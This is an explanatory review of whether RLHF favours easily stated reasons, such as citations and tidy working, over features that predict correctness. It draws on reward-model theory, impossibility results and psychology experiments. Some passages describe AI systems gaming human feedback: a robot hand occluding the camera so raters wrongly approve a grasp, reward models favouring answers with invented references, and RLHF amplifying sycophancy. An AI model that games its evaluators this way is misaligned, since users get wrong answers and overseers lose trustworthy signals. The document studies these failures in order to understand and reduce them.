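# Whether human preference feedback favours easily stated reasons over predictive ones

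## What human feedback rewards, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a remark about John McCain and a string of dated news items. After RLHF and related training, a model responds to the same words as if they were a question.

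In most judgements, a rater (a person who compares or scores model outputs to produce training data) sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of answers from 21 models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. It was also longer, fuller and more careful in tone, so the choice alone doesn't show which of these qualities mattered to the rater.

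### From a choice to a score

Developers turn such choices into scores with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it in the work that set the pattern for RLHF as developers now practise it. The formula gives each answer a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

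P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of how often the stronger one wins. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another, and it doesn't measure truth.

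A reward model is a second neural network that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which each answer is described by a list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. If raters pick answers with citations more often than the other features can explain, citations get a positive weight, whether or not cited answers tend to be right.

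The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers maximise the average score minus a penalty for how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from where they stood before this stage. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices, but they depend on the raters just as much.

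Debate, a proposal for supervising models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided, also uses human judgement. Two models argue in short turns, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Articulable and predictive features

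Suppose someone asks two models how much paint a room needs. One gives a round figure and links to a manufacturer's guide, but the guide doesn't contain that figure. The other adds up the walls one at a time, goes back to subtract the door it had missed, and gets the right number. A rater in a hurry can easily justify choosing the first answer by saying that it has a source.

The citation is an articulable feature, a property of an answer that a rater can readily notice and give as a reason for choosing it. The sound arithmetic in the other answer is a predictive feature, one that tracks whether the answer is correct. A feature can be predictive even if nobody can name it. For example, a decorator might glance at the two totals and feel that one is about right, without being able to say why, and still be responding to a feature that tracks correctness.

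Real raters do make the hurried choice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic told the crowdworkers comparing answers that lying isn't helpful. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues call probably one of the simplest possible "lies" to debunk. The researchers had not expected the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

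But the two kinds of feature overlap. Many citations do support their claims, and the visible working in the paint example is something a rater could both point to and rely on. A liking for citations is therefore no error in itself, and the question is about weights. Overweighting means giving a feature more influence on a choice than its relation to correctness warrants, as when the mere presence of a link outweighs a calculation that the rater could have followed. (A simple statistical model can make "warrants" exact.)

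Some features also influence a choice without appearing among the reasons given for it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants who first said how much seven attributes, such as factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures meant to capture the seven attributes. The reasons people gave for their choices matched their impressions of an answer better than its measurable features. So a rater may find a long answer informative and give that as the reason, when its length also influenced the choice. But people can state preferences about length, and participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers did give it less weight. Showing that raters reward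 something unrelated to correctness is therefore not enough to show that they reward what is easy to state.

### Three links

For RLHF to trade accuracy for easily stated reasons, three things must happen. Raters must give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words. The reward model must learn to do the same. Training against that reward model must then make the language model's reasoning easier to follow and check, but less accurate.

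*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object, seeing only flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers could not tell the difference in the pictures. A rater could easily have given "it's on the object" as a reason for approving an attempt, and the reason would have been wrong. However, the experiment involved no written reasoning, and the raters lacked information that a careful reader of text often has.

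With text, raters' preferences may not carry over to the reward model. Careless errors in different directions tend to cancel when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but a preference that most raters share does not. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Bai and colleagues found some evidence of this cancelling. Their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, yet the largest reward model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample of about 320 comparisons was poor.

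A reward model can also make mistakes that its raters did not make. A model that reads only text cannot tell working links from dead ones, so it could learn to favour links in general even if raters click them and reward the working ones. Bai and colleagues also report a test pair about American presidential elections. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a search, while the other explains the Electoral College at length, names a government website and gets the total number of electors wrong. Their reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. However, people wrote both answers, and the reward models had been trained only on answers written by language models, so the failure may have come more from unfamiliar material than from the raters' preferences.

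The last of the three links is the least secure. Even if a reward model overvalues citations, the drift penalty might keep the language model's reasoning much as it was, or other training, such as on mathematics with checkable answers, might counteract the effect. Having to set out steps that a reader can follow might even improve the reasoning. In the Anthropic work, RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and language. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher after RLHF when given no worked examples and about the same when given them. These results are evidence against a general loss of ability from RLHF, but weaker evidence against damage to reasoning, since most of the tests require a model to pick an option or complete a phrase, not to build an argument.

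### Recognising what nobody can define

There is also a serious case that preference feedback favours reasons people can't easily state, because researchers adopted comparisons to capture judgements that are hard to put into words. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors. They meant their method for tasks like this, where a person can "only *recognize* the desired behavior". Their raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically answered in three to five seconds and gave no reasons. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Bai and colleagues extended the idea to language, expecting human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". In the lecture *On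 "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, to show that choosing between them is far easier than writing a better one or saying what would make it better.

One argument is that RLHF should be the training method least likely to favour easily stated reasons. Raters compare responses without having to give a reason, so anything that influences them can affect their choice, including things they could never put into words. The reward model is a large network with no list of permitted features, so it can learn those influences too. A written rubric contains only what somebody managed to write down. If the argument is right, the danger lies in replacing RLHF with rubrics.

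*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's preferences written criteria and computer checks can capture. It uses 317 million everyday judgements, such as merging code, awarding paper prizes and upvoting stories, on 2.8 million texts. Spangher and colleagues compared two predictors of those judgements. One used only computer checks and written criteria, which language models had found and other language models applied. The other was unrestricted and learned directly from the texts and outcomes. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the shared preference that the unrestricted predictor could recover, though the shortfall reached 28% on individual coding tasks. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61 to 85%. When the two predictors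 disagreed about which academic paper would be well cited, the unrestricted one was right 4.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues do not go as far as calling the shortfall tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot tell, but they ruled out several simpler explanations, such as too few criteria or language models too weak to apply them well.

A model trained on choices can therefore learn preferences that a long search for criteria fails to put into words. It is less clear that this happens in RLHF, because the judgements in that study came from editors, reviewers and enthusiasts acting for their own purposes, whereas an RLHF rater compares two answers on request, often on an unfamiliar subject. Spangher and colleagues warn that people who know they are being observed tend to express preferences they can articulate. There is also some evidence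 that ordinary feedback data are fairly easy to describe. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that, across seven datasets, a small number of features that people can interpret accounted for most of the signal. Neither result quite measures whether raters can easily state their reasons, because a rater might not readily offer a feature that a researcher or language model can describe after a search.

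A deeper objection is that raters may have no settled preference to recognise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that raters often build a preference on the spot from whatever features are salient. If they are right, easily stated reasons can influence the choice even when raters aren't asked for a reason. When the researchers dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That shows the verdicts are unstable, but it doesn't show whether features that raters could put into words caused the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues also grant that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

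How reliably raters can recognise good work depends on what they can see. Anyone watching can tell whether a robot landed its backflip. Summaries of long documents are harder to judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. The more raters have to take on trust, the weaker the case for relying on recognition, and the more easily they can mistake a citation or a tidy argument for evidence that an answer is true.

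### When "less accurate" means something

An answer can be inaccurate only if there is a fact it could get wrong, and raters judge many things for which there is no such fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater can play. Under extension, the rater stands in for the system's designers and tries to choose as they would. Under evidence, the rater reports on a fact, either about the world (is this medication dosage correct?) or about a community (would its members find this phrase offensive?). Under authority, the rater helps decide how the system should behave, as one of a representative group of the public, and the choice counts because of who made it.

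Actual projects lean different ways. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally did not select raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes the first approach as extension and the second as evidence.

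A rater who prefers the wrong dosage because it came with a reference has made a mistake that a pharmacist can demonstrate. A rater can also misjudge what a community finds offensive, and a good poll would show it. Mistakes are harder to identify under extension, where the standard is the designers' own verdict. A rater swayed by footnotes is wrong only if the designers, looking carefully, would have chosen otherwise. Under authority, a choice can be hasty or badly informed, but there is no independent right answer for it to miss. The same is true of much of taste, such as Coyne's example of whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral. If raters like neutral prose in tidy paragraphs and the model learns to write it, RLHF has worked as intended.

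A single choice mixes these roles. Someone comparing two answers about a dosage reacts to the number, the tone, the layout and the source together, and the reward model, as Lambert points out, compresses everything into one score. A liking for citations is partly reasonable taste, since readers want something they can check, but it raises the score of a cited answer whether the dosage is right or wrong. Coyne's remedy is to have raters judge each quality separately. Measuring what RLHF does to accuracy requires questions whose answers are known independently of the raters, such as a mathematics problem with a proof or a forecast whose date has passed, so preferences between goldfish poems can't be used for this.

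## What theory predicts when articulable features are overweighted

Feedback from raters who overweight articulable features can still make a model more accurate. The effect depends on whether those features correlate positively or negatively with correctness among the answers the model already gives. This can be derived from a theoretical model with only two features.

### Two features

Suppose the answers to a question differ in only two ways. Let x₁ be the strength of an articulable feature, such as citations, and x₂ the strength of a predictive one, such as sound working, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average answer. An answer's quality is a weighted sum of the two, v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and the reward model's score is another weighted sum, w·x. The weights v reflect how each feature relates to correctness, so raters overweight citations when citations have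 a larger share of the weight in w than in v.

The drift penalty in RLHF is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Maximising average reward minus this penalty has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives. In the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores β higher than another, its odds against the other improve by a factor of about 2.7. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the starting model.

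If the features start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with variances and correlation collected in a matrix Σ, the multiplication slides the whole bell along without changing its shape. The average answer moves by Σw/β, and average quality changes by

vᵀΣw / β

The matrix matters because rewarding one feature also changes the other when the two are correlated. If well-cited answers tend to have worse working, rewarding citations makes the working worse.

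If v = (0.2, 1), citations are a weak sign of quality and sound working is a strong one. Raters with w = (1, 0.2) reverse these weights. When both features have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, quality changes by (0.4 + 1.04ρ)/β. It would change by (1.04 + 0.4ρ)/β if raters used the correct weights.

| Correlation between the features | Change in quality, citations overweighted | Change in quality, correct weights |
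|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.92/β | +1.24/β |
| 0 | +0.40/β | +1.04/β |
| −0.385 | 0 | +0.89/β |
| −0.5 | −0.12/β | +0.84/β |

The comparison is fair because, at any given correlation, the two sets of weights move the model equally far in KL terms. With uncorrelated features, the raters' mistake eliminates about 60% of the possible improvement. Quality still rises because even raters this wrong give some weight to good working, and citations are worth a little on their own.

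At a correlation of −0.5, however, citations go up by 0.9/β and soundness goes down by 0.3/β. Soundness matters five times as much, so the answers get worse. With the correct weights, soundness would rise by 0.9/β and citations would fall by 0.3/β. So when the features conflict, an improving model gives people fewer easily stated reasons to approve of its answers.

At a correlation of −0.5, quality falls once raters weight citations more than three times as heavily as soundness. At correlations above −0.2, overweighting citations never lowers quality in this example, even if raters look at nothing else. Overweighting alone slows improvement, and it lowers quality only when the features also trade off against each other. A short answer, for instance, may have room for references or for working but not both. In the paint example, the answer that went back to subtract a forgotten door was right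 partly because of that untidy correction.

### How far the result carries

The sign rule does not depend on bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version for any bounded property of an answer. Under ideal training, the property becomes more common exactly when its covariance with e^(reward/β) is positive across the starting model's answers to a prompt. When the penalty is strong, this condition reduces to a positive covariance with the reward itself. For quality in the two-feature model, that covariance is vᵀΣw.

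They tested the rule on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They took questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more replies, the selected ones became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The covariance predicted the direction of change in both groups, though this was a test of only one property.

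The linear part of the two-feature model is more doubtful. A tenth citation may help a reader far less than the first, but the formula gives them equal weight. The formula also lets quality rise or fall without limit as β shrinks, even though an answer can't be more than fully correct. The weights and the correlation probably vary between types of question, so a single training run could improve answers about paint while making answers about medication worse.

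The Gaussian assumption implies that two features are related in the same way among extreme answers as among ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that without it, a few rare, very high-scoring bad answers can dominate once training pushes hard, even if bad answers score lower on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study how a goal changes under increasingly strong selection on an imperfect measure of it. If the goal and the measure's error are both Gaussian, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. (In the worked example the error varies more, which is why quality can fall.) But they also construct a case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning it takes extreme values far more often than a bell curve allows, and there the goal falls towards its minimum. An example of such an extreme error would be an answer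 with forty invented references that scores higher than any honest answer can. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve this problem.

The theory does not give the size of the effect in practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' choices passes through the Bradley-Terry fit into the trained model, but concludes that the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems has not yet been measured.

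### When every choice is right

In the two-feature model, raters with the correct weights always improve quality. This result depends on the reward model recovering how much better one answer is than another, but a choice records only which answer won. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that losing this information can be enough to make the result fail, even when nobody has made a mistake.

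Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a fixed stock of skills, which they call circuits, each of which can produce an answer to any query. In this account, post-training adds no skills and changes only how queries are routed to them. The model maps each query to one of a limited number of internal representations, then maps that representation to a skill or a random mixture of skills. Because queries vastly outnumber representations, the model often can't match a query to the skill that suits it. As support, Zhao and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, that models learn to reason even from sample reasoning that is noisy and wrong, and that reasoning behaviours already occur in models before post-training. They describe whether post-training creates skills as a topic of lively debate, and their account would mislead if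 it does.

Their ideal raters report without error which of any two skills gives the answer with the higher utility on any query. Utility is a number that combines correctness, readability, style and whatever else matters. The developer can ask for as many comparisons as it likes, at any point in training.

Their smallest example has three queries, three skills and a model that cannot tell the queries apart, so it must use one skill for everything. These utilities fit the rankings and totals that they describe:

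| Skill | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Skill C is the best choice overall, though it doesn't come first on any query. Skill A wins under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a skill two points for each first place and one for each second place. A's narrow wins over C on the first two queries count for as much as its heavy loss to C on the third.

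RLHF follows the same rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when choices depend on something the reward model can't observe, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other material to information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though this helps the majority only slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal. If users had given scores instead, an ordinary regression would have recovered each option's average utility. The unobserved factor here is who is rating. Zhao and colleagues treat queries as the voters, so in their account the problem remains even if all raters agree about everything.

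### The square-root theorem

Zhao and colleagues prove that replacing RLHF with another algorithm that learns only from comparisons cannot guarantee a solution to this problem. For any such algorithm and any pretrained model with m skills, there is some set of utilities for which the best model that training could have reached is better than the one it does reach by a factor of at least a constant times √m. A hundredfold increase in the number of skills therefore makes the bound ten times worse. The result holds even if the utilities for each query add up to 1, so it is not an artefact of how they are scaled.

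Rankings don't show how much better one skill is than another, and the proof uses this. It divides the queries into about √m groups, so thoroughly mixed that no available routing can separate them well, with a different skill ranked first in each group. The algorithm chooses a routing based on these rankings. For each internal representation, there must then be some group whose top-ranked skill the trained model rarely uses. Suppose that getting the top-ranked skill matters greatly for queries in that group, while the choice of skill hardly matters for all the others. The rankings are unchanged, so the algorithm would still choose the same routing, and the model would rarely use the best skill for the only queries where the choice matters much.

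This is a worst case, with utilities chosen to make the algorithm perform badly. It does not show that ordinary tasks have such utilities, or that a typical model loses anything near a factor of √m.

Noise in the choices can also help, because under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, how often raters choose an answer reveals how much better it is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who disagree with each other but each choose according to that formula. They find that, without a KL constraint, RLHF's worst-case loss no longer grows with the number of options but depends on how decisively users choose. With the constraint, the loss can grow exponentially with that decisiveness, and if the comparison pairs are drawn in a correlated way, decisiveness places no limit on it.

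Zhao and colleagues doubt that real noise is so informative, because its relation to the strength of a preference is hard to verify. A different version of the formula also gives a worse bound, proportional to m. In that version the odds of choosing an answer depend on the ratio of the utilities, so a query where everything is at stake produces the same choices as one where almost nothing is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a related impossibility result. They point out that nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and that nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the frequencies match even though much more is at stake in the medical case. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the frequency cannot be observed.

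### Backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think reasoning suffers from this more than most things a model learns. A model that backtracks stops partway through a solution to check or redo an earlier step. This wastes the reader's time on an easy problem but may lead to a correct answer on a hard one. Backtracking is therefore a good candidate for skill C, which is decent everywhere but rarely the best.

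Suppose that backtracking gets 90 questions out of 100 right and that answering directly gets 60 of those same 90. On the 60 that both get right, a rater reasonably picks the direct answer because it is quicker to read. The rater also picks the direct answer on the 10 that both get wrong, because it wastes less time, but picks backtracking on the 30 that only backtracking gets right. Direct answers therefore win 70 comparisons to 30. If a correct answer is worth 1 and directness is worth 0.1, backtracking has the higher total value, 90 against 70. But a model that has to use one style throughout, and is trained only on which answer won, adopts the direct style and gets 30 fewer questions right. This happens even though no rater is biased or careless, because the small, legitimate advantage of directness decides more comparisons than the larger advantage of correctness.

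The evidence that backtracking is a general habit, used even when it isn't needed, comes from two small experiments. In the first, Zhao and colleagues corrupted models' reasoning on 25 questions while the models were generating it. Every 100 tokens (word fragments), they inserted "not", inserted "\*MEOW\*", or deleted five characters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, fell from 40% correct to 28%, 28% and 24% respectively. A version of the model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, started at 56% and scored 56%, 44% and 48%. The standard errors were about four points, so the reasoning model does seem more resistant to the corruption, though not immune. In the second experiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro classified the backtracking in R1's answers to ten questions, and labelled the vast majority of it unnecessary. R1 tried to fix or questioned steps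 that were already correct, or dropped a sound approach for no clear reason.

They then asked whether comparisons would penalise backtracking. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark, using a setting that makes its output unusually varied. They discarded the wrong answers and looked for pairs of correct ones in which only one contained backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro then chose between the two in place of a human rater. It was given either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT, which ask for helpful, truthful and correct answers and warn against rambling, or a short prompt stating that both solutions were correct and asking which was better.

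| Pairs and rater | Instructions | LiveBench: direct / backtracking | MATH: direct / backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking answer | Standard | 52% / 41% | 78% / 22% |
| Longest backtracking answer | Short | 70% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Shortest backtracking answer | Standard | 56% / 44% | 72% / 28% |
| Shortest backtracking answer | Short | 70% / 30% | 78% / 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as rater | Standard | 74% / 19% | 72% / 28% |
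| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as rater | Short | 78% / 19% | 78% / 22% |

The direct answer was always the shortest one available. Comparing it with the shortest backtracking answer was an attempt to control for length, and the preference for directness mostly persisted. The result is clear on MATH but weak on LiveBench under the standard instructions, where a 56 to 44 split across at most 50 pairs could easily be chance. The MATH figures for the last rater are identical to those in the length-controlled comparison, which may be a coincidence or a reporting error.

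The experiment tests only part of the theory. When both answers are correct, it is sensible to prefer the direct one, and the pairs leave out every question on which backtracking would have won by getting the right answer. The experiment supports the theory's first step, that backtracking loses when it isn't needed, but it doesn't show how often backtracking wins when it is needed, or which style would win overall. The rater was also a language model rather than a person, though people may well react similarly. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of people diagnosing errors in models' reasoning, found that participants struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning contained self-corrections, although people who find an answer hard to follow won't necessarily vote against it.

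More recent work also weakens the case that backtracking is the accurate strategy. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer rarely changes it. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. In about 87% of attempts, the model never considered more than one distinct answer, yet it proposed an answer about eight times on average in those attempts. When a model attempts the same question repeatedly, its shortest attempt tends to be its best. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that choosing the shortest attempt on mathematics benchmarks beat choosing one at random by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B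 at 60 competition problems and found more revision in the wrong attempts than in the correct ones.

A struggling model probably backtracks more, so these patterns don't prove that backtracking causes errors. The two-feature model's prediction doesn't depend on the cause, though. Idealised training only makes existing answers more or less likely, so if the tidier answers to a question are already the more accurate ones, rewarding tidiness raises accuracy, at least at first. Overweighting tidiness could do harm if it were negatively correlated with accuracy, but in these reasoning models the correlation seems to be positive. This is less reassuring because these models had already learned to reason at length, and because a model rewarded for brevity may become brief on every question, including those where checking helps.

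Developers can also hide a model's checking from raters. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) trained a model to write out its thoughts before responding but showed the judge only the response, so the judge could not penalise a thought for being untidy. Further training does not always make such thoughts tidier. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter chat model's planning longer and more iterative, with the model revisiting earlier parts of its plan.

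### What would help

Zhao and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can tell raters to reward a behaviour, or at least not to mark down backtracking that turns out to be unnecessary, but only if they already know the behaviour is valuable. Raters could also declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. This would remove the 60 narrow wins in the example above, but it suits only tasks where success is roughly yes or no. Zhao and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to collect a few judgements of magnitude along with the choices, by having raters flag especially poor answers or record how strong their preferences are. Earlier work on voting implies that the number of these judgements needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of skills to keep the worst-case loss below a fixed factor.

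Whitfill and Slocum ran a similar test. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five raters said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They said this took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the two models favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. The model trained on amounts did slightly better where the answers differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). The theory predicts this shift, although the gain in substance is small and the money was hypothetical.

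Asking for amounts does not correct overweighting, since a rater who is too impressed by citations will offer too much for them. Correcting it requires adjusting the reward. In the two-feature example with a correlation of −0.5, cutting the weight on citations from 1 to anything below 0.6 makes quality rise again. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest reward penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a detector that recognises sycophancy reliably, even while the model is learning to score well against it.

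## Psychology experiments on choosing and judging with reasons

Long before anyone trained a language model on preferences, psychologists asked whether people give too much weight to what they can easily put into words. Their subjects chose between beers, apartments, posters and basketball teams. Some researchers tested whether people pick the option they can best defend. Others had people write down their reasons and checked whether their judgement got worse.

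### Picking the option with the best reason

In *Reason-based choice* (1993), Shafir, Simonson and Tversky proposed that people who can't decide between options often look for or construct reasons to settle the conflict and to justify the choice to themselves and others. Someone choosing between a cheap beer and a better one, for example, may not know how much the better taste is worth. In standard economic theory, this person has a value for each beer and takes the one with the higher value. If Shafir and colleagues are right, the person may instead choose whichever beer they have a better argument for.

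These two accounts usually predict the same choice. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gives the example of someone who buys a loaf because it tastes good. The taste is a reason, but it is also what makes the bread valuable, so describing it as a reason adds nothing to the explanation. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter needs a reason for choosing an option that is unrelated to how good the option is. Adding a third option to the choice can supply such a reason.

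Simonson offered students a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another at $2.80 with a rating of 75. With only these two options, 31% chose the $1.90 beer. Other students also saw a $2.20 beer with a rating of 65, which is plainly a worse buy than the $1.90 beer. Only about 2% chose it, but the $1.90 beer's share rose to 43%. When the third beer instead cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75, making it plainly worse than the $2.80 beer, the $1.90 beer's share fell to 19%. Researchers call this the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a third option is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the other original option.

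Simonson and Tversky (1992) explain that this conflicts with standard theory, under which a consumer who prefers one of two brands shouldn't reverse that preference because a third becomes available. The students also couldn't have learned much about beer from the third option, since Simonson had told them the range of prices and ratings on the market. But it let them say something in favour of one of the beers that was true regardless of anyone's tastes.

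The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies between two others. In an experiment by Simonson, half the students preferred an apartment 6 miles away with a condition rating of 75 to one 11 miles away with a rating of 90. Simonson then described a third apartment, 1 mile away with a rating of 60, and told students it was unavailable. This put the 6-mile apartment in the middle, and 66% chose it. Across eleven such comparisons, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the compromise.

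### Expecting to justify a choice

If reasons drive these effects, the effects should grow when people expect to explain themselves. Simonson tested this with 372 marketing students. He promised some of them confidentiality and told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name, and that the class would evaluate those choices and might ask for a justification. The results for the $2.80 beer were as follows.

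| Third beer on offer | Chose the $2.80 beer, confidential | Chose the $2.80 beer, expecting to justify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 73% |
| One clearly worse than the $2.80 beer | 67% | 87% |
| One clearly worse than the $1.90 beer | 57% | 53% |

Changing the third beer shifted one beer's share of choices by 10 points among students whose choices were confidential and by 34 points among those who expected to justify them. Across the two beers and two cars Simonson tested, the shift averaged about 17 points more in the second group.

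Simonson summarised the choices with a multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, so his estimates are on the same scale as a reward model's scores. He controlled for how important each student had said price, quality and the other attributes were. An option that clearly beat a third option still gained 1.17 points among students whose choices were confidential and 1.61 points among those who expected to justify their choices. If two options were otherwise equal, the one with this advantage would be chosen 76% of the time in the first group and 83% in the second. Expecting to justify a choice therefore strengthened the attraction effect, but almost three-quarters of the effect was present when choices were confidential.

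The results for the compromise effect were less clear. Expecting to justify a choice strengthened the effect in a pilot study of 147 students, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 points and could easily have been due to chance. Simonson suspected that students at two of the three universities hadn't taken the threat of a class discussion seriously. At his own university, the difference was significant.

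What people expect an audience to think may be a better explanation. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how the class would react to particular choices. They expected an option that clearly beat another to be easier to justify and to attract less criticism. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism too, but not to be easier to justify, and some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy". The compromise effect is therefore weak evidence that people choose what they can argue for, since they may be choosing what is hard to criticise. Similarly, a rater could pick a heavily hedged answer because nobody could object to it, even if the rater had little to say in its favour.

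Simonson also had graduate students think aloud while choosing. One had rated distance 10 out of 10 in importance for choosing a supermarket, and variety 4 out of 10. This student first chose supermarket A, the nearest, then noticed that C had more items than B and was half a mile closer, and switched to C. C's advantages over B don't show that it is better than A, but they gave the student a definite fact to base the choice on.

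Simonson concluded that such reasons mostly break ties, when weighing the options hasn't produced a clear preference. If so, relying on them does the chooser little harm, because the options were nearly equal anyway. The harm could be greater in preference data, because a reward model trained on thousands of these choices, with no information about how close they were, can learn to strongly favour whatever broke the ties.

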